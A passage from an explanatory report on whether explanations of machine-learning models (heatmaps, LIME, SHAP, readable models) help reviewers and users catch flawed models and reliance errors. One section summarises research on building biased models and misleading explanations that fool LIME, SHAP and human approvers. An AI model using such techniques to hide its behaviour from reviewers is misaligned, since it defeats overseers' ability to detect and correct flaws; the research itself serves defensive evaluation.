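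|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heatmaps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. Each kind lowered the model's median rating from 4 to 3, but 3 is the midpoint of the scale, and a hesitant committee could still launch a model with that rating. The influential training images lowered the sound model's rating just as much. People rejected the faulty model only when they received both a warning and concept scores, which measure how strongly the output depends on a concept that the user names and illustrates in advance.

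Reviewers find a flaw more easily if they already suspect it, partly because a local explanation covers only one image. If 2% of a hospital's X-rays carry the tag, a reviewer who examines 20 at random has a 67% chance of seeing none. A reviewer who suspects the tag can choose tagged images to examine. Adebayo and colleagues add that the reviewer must request the explanation for the class linked to the tag, because the software computes a separate map for each possible answer.

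A heatmap also shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the background is highlighted, the cause might be blur, colour or some object. Someone who has never thought of blur has no reason to favour that explanation.

A reviewer who already suspects that the model relies on the tag doesn't need a heatmap, because adding the tag to other images and counting the changed predictions is a more direct test. A lender can do the same by changing only the postcode on past applications. An explanation would be most valuable for raising a suspicion in the first place, but the heatmaps did worst at this. The doctors in the pneumonia project, or a comparison of the model's accuracy at different hospitals, may be better sources of suspicion.

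*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all kinds of explanation, and argues that some of them may reveal unknown spurious signals. This is plausible, since most of the heatmaps of faulty and sound models in the 2022 study differed noticeably, even on images without the tag. But a reviewer usually has no sound copy of the model for comparison, and a difference measured by software helps an approver only if someone can interpret it.

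### Reassuring explanations of a biased model

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested what happens when someone deliberately uses an explanation to hide a model's flaws. They used records of about 32,000 American defendants released on bail. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most often chose to exclude race and gender, and to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court.

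Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the reverse, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts that the students wanted. They also wrote three explanations of it, each a short set of rules that imitated its predictions. In the main experiment, 41 of the students each saw either the model itself or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Share of predictions that match the model | Would deploy it |
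|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and the two preferred facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the two preferred facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten people each, so the gap between 70% and 88% could be due to chance, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large for that. Explanations that mentioned race and gender were as effective a warning as the model itself, but those that left them out reversed the decision, even though all the students had read that the explanations described correlations, not causes.

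The trick works because an explanation can match a model's predictions without using the same factors. Suppose everyone in one ethnic group lives in a town's northern district and nobody else does. If a lender's model rejects applicants from that group, an explanation based on district instead of ethnicity would match every decision and get a perfect score. The two would give different results for someone who had moved across town, but the data includes no such person. Real correlations are weaker, yet the rules that left out race and gender still matched more than 97% of the biased model's predictions.

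A builder could accidentally produce the same effect by picking the most sensible-looking of several explanations that match the model about equally well.

A dishonest builder can also deliberately fool the standard explanation tools. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed how to build a model that discriminates by race or gender in real cases but looks harmless in LIME and SHAP explanations. Both methods test the model on altered records, which can differ noticeably from those of real people, so the builder can make the model discriminate only on the real ones. *SHLIME* (2025) is an attempt to make the tools harder to fool.

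Running LIME or SHAP independently does not protect an approver against a model built to deceive these methods. Comparing outcomes on real cases is more informative. A lender that checks refusal rates by group will see any difference, whatever the explanation shows, but it then has to work out whether the difference is justified.

### When the methods disagree

Even honest builders can get conflicting explanations of the same prediction from different methods. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One data scientist described a refused loan where a bankruptcy contributed to the refusal in one explanation and weighed against it in another.

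Krishna and colleagues measure disagreement in several ways. Suppose that two methods list the four most important features behind one of the lender's refusals:

| Rank | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Late payments | Late payments |
| 2 | Income | Loan size |
| 3 | Loan size | Income |
| 4 | Age of account | Postcode |

Feature agreement is the share of features that appear in both lists, here 3 out of 4. Rank agreement counts only the features in the same position in both lists, here 1 out of 4. An approver might not mind the swapped positions but should care a great deal about the postcode. Rank agreement treats both kinds of difference the same way. Feature agreement ignores the swap and falls only because of the postcode, but it would fall just as far if the unmatched feature were harmless.

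The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets. The methods tended to disagree more as models became more complex and the number of features grew. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top words the same rank. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when both scored large patches, but two methods that scored individual pixels had almost no correlation (0.001).

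Two explanations can disagree without either being wrong, because methods define importance differently. Similarly, the two comparisons allowed under Regulation B can give different main reasons for the same refusal. The disagreement becomes a problem when someone has to choose between the explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. When people chose one of the explanations, they seemed to favour popular methods, picking SHAP in about two-thirds of the conflicts that included it.

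*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more. Builders would then have fewer conflicting explanations to discuss with stakeholders, but approvers could lose a useful warning, because disagreement shows that the chart on the screen is one of several possible charts.

### Misreading an honest chart

Even an accurate chart can mislead readers who don't question it. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. Six used a readable model of the same general type as the pneumonia model, and five used SHAP with a more complex model. The researchers built six common problems into the exercise and gave participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

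| Problem | Participants who noticed it |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' missing ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer recorded under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice, in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| A model from 1994 data proposed for use today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples to work out how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

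On average, each person found 2.5 of the six, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The false ages produced an obvious spike at 38. One participant noticed it, wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and concluded that it made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test and was reassured when the result matched SHAP's, but the test used the same corrupted ages, so a match was almost guaranteed.

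Several participants trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. Their reasoning resembles Daniel's defence of the missing feature at DeltaTribe, except that these data scientists weren't selling anything and had convinced themselves to accept the result.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with some experience of machine learning. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, which suggests they read the charts, but they rated it no less ready for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants leaned towards deploying the model, often because its performance figures looked good. More experienced participants were less easily swayed by the rearranged charts.

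Survey participants had nothing to lose if the model failed, so someone approving a real deployment might examine the model more carefully. But that person would usually have less training than the participants and would hear about the model from a colleague who wanted it approved.

### What makes a flaw harder to miss

Readable models are the most direct remedy. The people in the survey answered questions about the readable model more accurately than questions about SHAP charts, and found it less work. They were also more sceptical when its charts made no sense. People can still miss problems in a readable model, though, as the participant who accepted the spike at 38 did. Larger models are also harder to read in full. Caruana and colleagues could inspect the 56 terms of their pneumonia model one by one. Their model of hospital readmissions had more than 4,000, so they showed the six most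 important terms for each of three patients. They could have missed a dangerous curve that mattered to few patients.

If the organisation needs a complex model, it should test the explanation method before relying on it. A quick first check is to randomise the model's weights and see whether the explanations change. A more demanding test, based on the 2022 study, is to train a copy of the model with a known flaw and see whether the method and the reviewers find it. The reviewers also need to see sound models, because a method that flags every model is useless. A lender could create a flaw like the hospital tag by adding a meaningless branch code to the applications of people who defaulted. If its reviewers approve the flawed copy, their approval of the real model isn't good evidence that the model is sound.

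The organisation should also choose the method, its settings and the cases to explain before anyone sees the results. This limits the builder's freedom to present the most flattering of several conflicting charts. The earlier calculation showed that such freedom can make a plausible list almost useless as evidence. Fixing the method in advance does not make it faithful, so the organisation should choose it after the test with planted flaws.

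Independent reviewers help most when they can ask their own questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six of their law students explore the biased model interactively, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one was willing to deploy it. Six people are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the rest of the evidence, because a student who can ask about race doesn't depend on someone else choosing to mention it. Reviewers who suspect deception also need the training data and code, not just query access to the model.

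Some researchers would stop relying on post-hoc explanations as a source of trust. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a position paper with contributors from universities and companies including Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. They accept that the tools help with debugging, but argue that an explanation simple enough to follow must differ from the complex model it describes, so it must be unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Instead, they want domain experts to verify a model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

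Their argument from simplicity is too broad, because a short statement can be exactly true of a complicated model. One example is a guarantee that a higher grade average never lowers an applicant's score. Their case for verification is stronger, but the pneumonia project shows how verification could fail. Real outcomes would have confirmed that asthma patients rarely died. An expert could have caught the problem by giving the neural network two patients who differed only in asthma, but only after thinking to test for asthma. People could see the problem in the readable rule without thinking of asthma first.

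## Do explanations help users tell right predictions from wrong ones?

Explanations usually don't help users tell right predictions from wrong ones. In most experiments, they either made no clear difference or led people to follow a model more often whether it was right or wrong. Following the model more often can still raise accuracy a little, because the models are right more often than not. But users such as loan officers and doctors see one prediction at a time, and an approver who relies on them to catch the model's errors needs to know what they do when it is wrong.

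### Measuring reliance

If a loan officer and a model both refuse an applicant, the officer may have followed the model or reached the same decision alone. Researchers therefore often ask people to decide first, then show them the model's advice and let them change their minds. Raees and Papangelis found a sequence like this in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

It allows researchers to calculate two measures, which Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, take from a 2023 framework by Max Schemmer and colleagues. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the same definitions:

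relative AI reliance = cases where the person switches to the model's right answer ÷ all cases where the person starts out wrong and the model is right

relative self-reliance = cases where the person keeps a right answer ÷ all cases where the person starts out right and the model is wrong

| Officer's first decision | Model's advice | What the officer should do | Measure that counts the case |
|---|---|---|---|
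| Wrong | Right | Switch | Relative AI reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Keep the first decision | Relative self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Keep the first decision | Neither |
| Wrong | Wrong | Reject both | Neither |

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. An officer who always follows the model gets 1 for relative AI reliance and 0 for relative self-reliance, while one who ignores it gets the reverse. Only someone who can tell good advice from bad will do well on both.

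The measures exclude cases where the officer and the model make the same mistake. An explanation might help the officer catch the mistake, for example by showing that the model had misread an income figure, but neither measure would include that improvement.

An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, considers only the final decision. It counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, even if the person had made the same mistake before seeing the advice. Ten of the 22 experiments used this approach and ten used Schemmer's. The other two used odds ratios to measure how strongly the advice shifted people towards better or worse decisions. According to Casolin and colleagues, these ratios capture the same effects as Schemmer's proportions.

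The way researchers average the results also affects the score. People who start with many wrong answers contribute more cases to relative AI reliance, so a few of them can dominate a pooled figure. Casolin and colleagues avoid this by calculating a score for each person and averaging the scores. But they give a score of 50% to anyone who never disagrees with the model, since that person has no relevant cases, and this pulls the group's average towards 50%.

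### When higher accuracy does harm

Suppose the lender asks its loan officers to review 100 old applications whose outcomes it knows. The officers disagree with the model on 40 of them. The model is right on 30 of these, and the officers are right on the other 10. Some officers see only the model's recommendation, while others also see an explanation. Suppose also that the explanation makes no difference to the other 60 applications.

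| | Recommendation only | Recommendation and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Officer switches to the model's right answer | 15 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Relative AI reliance | 50% | 80% |
| Officer keeps a right answer when the model is wrong | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 50% |
| Right decisions in the 40 disagreements | 23 | 29 |

With the explanation, the officers make six more right decisions, so a test of accuracy would count it as a success. But they are no better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The explanation makes them more likely to follow the model's advice whether it is right or wrong, by 30 percentage points in each case, so they now accept five of its errors instead of two. The odds that they follow the model quadruple in both cases, from 1:1 to 4:1 when it is right and from 1:4 to 1:1 when it is wrong.

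Whether the lender benefits depends on what the errors cost:

net benefit = 9 × saving from each corrected human error − 3 × cost of each extra model error accepted

The explanation does net harm if accepting a model error costs more than three times what correcting a human error saves. Suppose each officer error is refusing a good applicant, which loses $1,000 in profit, and each model error is approving someone who defaults, which loses $5,000. Correcting nine officer errors then saves $9,000, but accepting three model errors costs $15,000, so the explanation leaves the lender $6,000 worse off despite the higher accuracy.

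The result also depends on how often the model is wrong in the test. If the 40 disagreements had been split evenly, the same percentages would have produced six more correct switches and six fewer correct refusals, with no change in accuracy. If the model had made no errors, a more persuasive explanation could only have raised accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the diagnostic advice was correct, to keep the pilot short. Its accuracy gain therefore can't show whether explanations would help anyone catch a wrong diagnosis.

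### Results from bird photographs

Casolin and colleagues applied the two measures to 274 people, who identified bird species in 12 photographs with an image model's help. The model was right about seven of the 12, roughly as often as people working alone. One group saw only its suggestions. Another also saw SHAP feature attributions, which highlighted parts of the photograph. A third saw similar photographs from the training data, and a fourth saw those photographs with highlighting.

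| What participants saw | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Feature attributions | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with attributions | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups improved with advice, but the group without explanations ended up with the highest accuracy. As in the lender's case, people shown similar examples made more correct switches but resisted the model's errors less. Scores varied widely within each group, and Casolin and colleagues found no evidence that any kind of explanation improved either type of reliance. They did find that explanations containing examples were associated with more reliance on wrong suggestions.

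In another part of the experiment, participants used the explanations to predict what the model would suggest for new photographs, and examples seemed to help them do this. A person can therefore learn to predict a model's answers without learning when those answers are wrong.

The 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues had a better result. According to Casolin and colleagues' summary, feature attributions led people to accept good advice more often (relative AI reliance), but didn't significantly change how often they rejected bad advice (relative self-reliance). An approver would most want people to get better at rejecting bad advice.

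*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a newer experiment, found that adding plain-language explanations improved appropriate reliance. It warns against treating this as evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. Appropriate reliance rose by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when it gave its advice in parts. But explanations changed how often participants followed the AI by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Participants overrode 40.0% of its wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

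### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI) gives the best estimate of the average effect. It combines 33 experiments from 27 articles, all on tasks where each answer is right or wrong. The comparison of advice with and without explanations covers 7,706 participants, and the comparison of explained advice with no support covers about 4,589.

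| Comparison | Improvement, in standard deviations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained advice against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| The same, with only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |

If people's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, adding explanations to the advice would raise accuracy by about 0.9 points. Someone with average results in the explanation group would outperform about 54% of people who saw only the advice, and about 70% of people who had no support. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction rather than the explanation.

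The estimate of 0.09 may also be too high. Weaker studies tended to report larger benefits, reaching 0.28 for the four at high risk of bias. Common problems included unclear methods of assigning people to groups and excluding participants after the experiment had begun. Without these four studies, the interval includes zero, so the data are consistent with a small benefit or none.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reached a similar estimate from much less evidence (nine articles). It found that adding explanations to AI advice improved users' performance by 0.07 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and that advice with explanations improved it by 0.59 compared with no support. The analysis counted a displayed confidence score as an explanation, whereas Haag counted it as part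 of ordinary advice.

Schemmer and colleagues also estimated a range of −0.59 to 0.74 for the true effect of explanations in a new setting. Even with an average effect close to zero, explanations could help a good deal in some settings and do damage in others, and the lender can't tell from the average which kind of setting it has.

Choosing a different kind of explanation doesn't reliably solve the problem. In Haag's analysis, feature attributions raised accuracy by 0.11 standard deviations and examples raised it by 0.07, while counterfactuals lowered it by 0.02, but the differences between them were small enough to be chance. Haag also points out that accuracy doesn't measure calibration. Explanations could produce all of these averages by making people more likely to follow models that are usually right.

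### Beer, books and law-school questions

Many early experiments couldn't test whether people recognise a model's errors, because the model was much better at the task than they were. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's help, while the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anything that made people follow the model more often would have raised their accuracy, and using the model alone would have been most accurate. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) makes this point and reports the same pattern in all eight earlier tasks it compared, including one on loan defaults.

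They therefore chose tasks at which people and the model were about equally good. Their studies involved 1,626 online workers. Some judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the model was right about 42 of the 50. Others answered 20 questions like those in law school admission tests, at which the model was 65% accurate. Everyone learned after each answer whether it was right. The workers judging reviews also earned a bonus if they got more than 90% right, which they couldn't do just by following the model.

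The main comparison was between people who saw the model's answer with a confidence score and people who also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the model, according to LIME. On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

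The overall accuracy figures combine two opposite effects. For beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Because the model was right about 42 beer reviews and wrong about eight, a gain of one percentage point on its right answers would offset a loss of more than five points on its wrong ones. A product manager who looked only at overall accuracy could see no change even if users had become much worse at catching errors.

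Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong about a book review, explanations improved people's accuracy by about 5% compared with confidence scores alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest this was because most people could see these mistakes without help. After spotting a few obvious errors, they may have relied on the model less. This fits the husky experiment, where the students could easily recognise that snow was irrelevant.

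Better explanations didn't change the result. For reviews, one of the researchers selected convincing phrases by hand, and people did no better with these than with the software's highlights. For the law-school questions, the researchers adapted explanations from a preparation book and wrote a supporting argument for each wrong option, so when the model chose wrongly, participants read a competent argument for its answer, as they might from a language model today.

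A confidence score may be more useful than an explanation because it directly estimates how likely a prediction is to be right. A loan officer who sees a score of 60% can tell that the model is often wrong in cases like this one, which a list of features wouldn't show. However, the score has to match how often the model is actually right. Bansal and colleagues had to correct the model's scores before their experiment because the original scores matched its accuracy poorly.

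### A price model that people could read

Readable models avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations, but users can still miss the models' errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and participants saw either its whole formula or only its predictions. All participants saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the model was presented.

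People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary apartments than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature version. Following it more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than they were.

To see how people handled a large error, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who were shown the formula could see both the number of bathrooms and how much it added for each bathroom, yet in three of the four experiments they corrected this overestimate less than people who weren't shown it.

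The most likely reason is that the formula distracted them from the apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this by showing some participants a message that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. Seeing the formula was also no disadvantage in the experiment where people gave their own estimates before seeing the model.

The researchers had seen from the same formula that the model would overprice extra bathrooms, so they knew what sort of apartment to invent. A readable model therefore helped people who were looking for a flaw, had time to study the formula and could choose the test case, but not people who were estimating one price after another. This is a good reason for the lender to give its reviewers the full model, but not necessarily to keep it on loan officers' screens all day.

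### Doctors given a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues ran a large test with clinicians rather than online workers, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023 and described by Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the test, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

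The Hospitalist reports that clinicians were randomly assigned to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231). Each clinician assessed nine cases. Six of these came with a prediction, according to PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). The explanation was a heatmap of the chest X-ray.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

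| What the clinicians saw | Change in diagnostic accuracy, from about 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model, with heatmap | +4.4 percentage points |
| Biased model | −11.3 percentage points |

Heatmaps did not help clinicians recover the accuracy they lost with the biased model. The maps highlighted signs irrelevant to pneumonia, such as the low bone density common in older patients. A clinician who recognised that these signs were irrelevant could have rejected the prediction. Jabbour says clinicians have to understand both how to read the map and what it shows.

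The figures also show how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a model works like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest, its overall effect without explanations turns negative once the biased behaviour affects more than 2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%, of patients. If explanations increase the gain to 4.4 points and leave the loss unchanged, the limit rises to about 28%. The hospital would then get better diagnoses on average, even though clinicians were no better at noticing the bias. Patients aged 80 or over could still be worse off than with no AI.

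Specialists reading brain scans also gained little from explanations. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 MRI scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heatmap as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The last increase was not statistically significant, and some of it may have come from reading the scans again.

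### Trust can rise without better judgement

Explanations are more clearly associated with trust than with accuracy. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and reports a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust, using a random-effects model, which allows the true relationship to differ between studies. If the relationship were the same in every study, explainability would account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

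This figure needs caution because the paper is inconsistent. The text gives the same correlation as 0.194, with a different interval. A measure of the strength of the evidence is 17.1 in the table and 7.68 in the text. The paper also calls the correlation both moderate and weak, although 0.1 to 0.3 is weak on its own scale. These inconsistencies don't change the general conclusion that the link is positive and small.

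If each study had compared two equal groups, one with explanations and one without, a correlation of 0.196 would mean a difference in trust of about 0.4 standard deviations, more than four times the 0.09 that Haag found for performance. This comparison is rough because the studies differ and many may not have randomly assigned people to see explanations. In a survey, people who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand.

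Trust also doesn't reliably predict what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who said they relied on the AI more tended to follow its advice more often, but their answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were more confident in the model than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely.

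Users can also find an explanation helpful when it doesn't improve their decisions. On the law-school questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, 63% of one group with explanations said the AI's assistance was useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, though the two groups were about equally accurate. A product manager who surveyed these users would probably keep the explanations, but would see no reason to after measuring the accuracy of their decisions.

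### What clinicians' trust can tell an approver

The evidence on clinicians' trust is mixed and mostly weak. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, 2024) reviewed ten studies available by March 2023. Explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending partly on how clear and coherent they were. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias. One involved only two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust.

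Individual studies show why an approver needs separate evidence on trust, accuracy and calibration. In a study of chest X-rays, non-radiologist physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice came with marks on the image, but the marks had little or no effect on their trust in the AI or their confidence in their own diagnoses. Radiologists' accuracy did not significantly improve. In another study, 41 doctors and pharmacists were more inclined to accept chemotherapy recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

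If a pilot shows that explanations raised trust, the approver can expect staff to be more willing to use the model, but can't conclude that they will use it well. If accuracy also rose, the model and its explanations were useful for the mix of cases in the pilot. They could become less useful if the model starts to make more errors, or if its errors are unusually expensive. Only results that separate right predictions from wrong ones show whether reliance is calibrated, and the pilot must include enough wrong predictions to measure this. For a model that is wrong 5% of the time, 200 cases would contain only about ten errors, and the loan officers might make some of the same errors without the model.

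In interviews with 16 doctors and pharmacists, researchers found some reasons why explanations fail to calibrate trust. People misunderstood explanations, used them only to confirm what they already thought, or skipped them when they seemed long, redundant or irrelevant to the case. A busy loan officer has less time than a volunteer in a study, and so may be more likely to skip them.

### From users to launch decisions

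Almost none of these experiments studied people deciding whether to launch a model. Participants judged apartments, reviews, birds or patients, usually one at a time. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not investigate whether people adopt a model, but they suggest that simple models might appeal to people more. If so, an explanation could help get a useful model approved and then do little to help its users, or even make its errors harder to catch.

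The participants also rarely had experience with the decision. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and seven used a simulated AI. An executive choosing between models has more time than an online worker and can ask for more tests, but usually sees only explanations that someone else selected.

An experiment on approval would need to separate sound models from flawed ones, as the reliance measures separate right predictions from wrong ones. Approvers would give a first opinion on several models of both kinds and then see the explanations. The researchers would count how often approvers dropped their doubts about the sound models and how often they kept their doubts about the flawed ones. The study of dog-breed models by Adebayo and colleagues comes closest to this design, since it included both kinds of model, but participants rated the models without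 first giving an opinion.

Even without such an experiment, user studies are relevant to a common argument for launching a model, that staff will see the explanations and catch its mistakes. The clinicians in Jabbour's study became less accurate with the biased model, even though they had medical training and the heatmaps pointed to the wrong part of the X-ray. A lender whose case for launch depends on loan officers catching mistakes should first measure how often they reject the model's wrong answers with and without the explanation.

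## When do explanations make reliance more appropriate?

Explanations improve reliance mainly when people can use them to check a model's answer more easily than they could work it out themselves. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives this as the reason a few experiments found clear benefits and most did not. Explanations of credit scores rarely meet this condition. A lender may gain more from accurate confidence scores, from practice on cases with known outcomes, or from a procedure that makes loan officers think before they see the model's advice.

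### Checking a maze and checking a credit score

Suppose a model classifies a large maze as solvable. Without an explanation, the only way to check this is to solve the maze. If the model also draws a route, anyone can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Fok and Weld compare this to mathematical problems that are very slow to solve but quick to check. One is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour a network so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may take a very long search, but checking a finished one only requires looking at each link once.

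Even a poor model is useful if people can check its answers perfectly. They accept the right answers and solve the other cases themselves, so

accuracy of person and model together = a + (1 − a) × h

where a is the model's accuracy and h is the person's, assuming the person does equally well on the cases the model gets wrong. In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a model that sorts images into 1,000 classes is right only 10% of the time. It still raises the accuracy of someone who is right 50% of the time to 55%.

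If the drawn route crosses a wall, it doesn't support the model's answer, but the maze may still have an exit. How much a route helps also depends on the question. If the model had to name the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that drawing one route would help little, because the person would still have to find the other two.

When the applicant's late payments add 0.22 to a predicted default risk of 0.40, the loan officer can confirm the late payments but can't use the explanation to confirm that the risk is 0.40 rather than 0.25. Waiting to see whether the applicant repays doesn't help much either. Fok and Weld imagine two identical applications that receive the same prediction, but one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the officer should have followed the model in one case and rejected it in the other, even though the applications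 were identical. They propose judging the officer's strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate if the officer follows the model whenever it is likely to do better than the officer would. Judging when the model is likely to do better requires a track record, which feature attributions don't provide.

Attributions can still show that a model is relying on something absurd, such as a lung-cancer model that uses a mark outside the lung. But a model can be wrong for a sensible reason or right for an absurd one. An officer who correctly rejects a prediction also still has to assess the application from scratch.

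On this account, an explanation's faithfulness is largely irrelevant for a single decision. A route that leads out of the maze proves there is an exit, however the model found it. Faithfulness matters more to a reviewer who wants to know how the model will behave on other cases.

Fok and Weld support their account with 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations in 24 of these did not let people verify the model's answer. In 21 of the 24, people working with the model failed to beat the better of the two alone. In the other three they succeeded, but the predictions and confidence scores might have been enough without the explanations. In all five tasks where explanations did allow verification, people and model together did better than either alone. However, Fok and Weld could already see the experiments' results when they classified the tasks. The five tasks were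 also limited to a maze and four kinds of question answering, so they provide little evidence about forecasts such as loan defaults.

### Effort and reward

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer, and accept the model's answer when checking isn't worth it. Across five experiments, 731 online workers had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to people's own accuracy in pilot tests. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted.

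| What the researchers changed | Effect on over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Drew the AI's route in small or medium mazes | No clear change |
| Drew the AI's route in large mazes | Fell |
| Gave written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a drawn route, in medium or large mazes | Rose to about the level with no explanation |
| Turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, in large mazes | Fell to zero, among only 15 people |
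| Raised the bonus for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents, in large mazes | Fell |

In the small mazes (10 by 10 squares), people could find the exit almost as quickly as they could trace a route, so the drawing saved them little time. In the large mazes (50 by 50), it saved them a long search, and accuracy also rose. The researchers had expected a benefit in the medium mazes too but didn't find one.

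Written directions were harder to follow than the drawing of the same route. This is discouraging for companies that use language models to turn charts into paragraphs, since even a fluent paragraph can take longer to check than the chart.

In the last experiment, people could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for drawn routes than for written directions. People therefore valued explanations most in roughly the conditions where over-reliance fell.

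The effect of the bonus follows from a simple rule. Checking pays if

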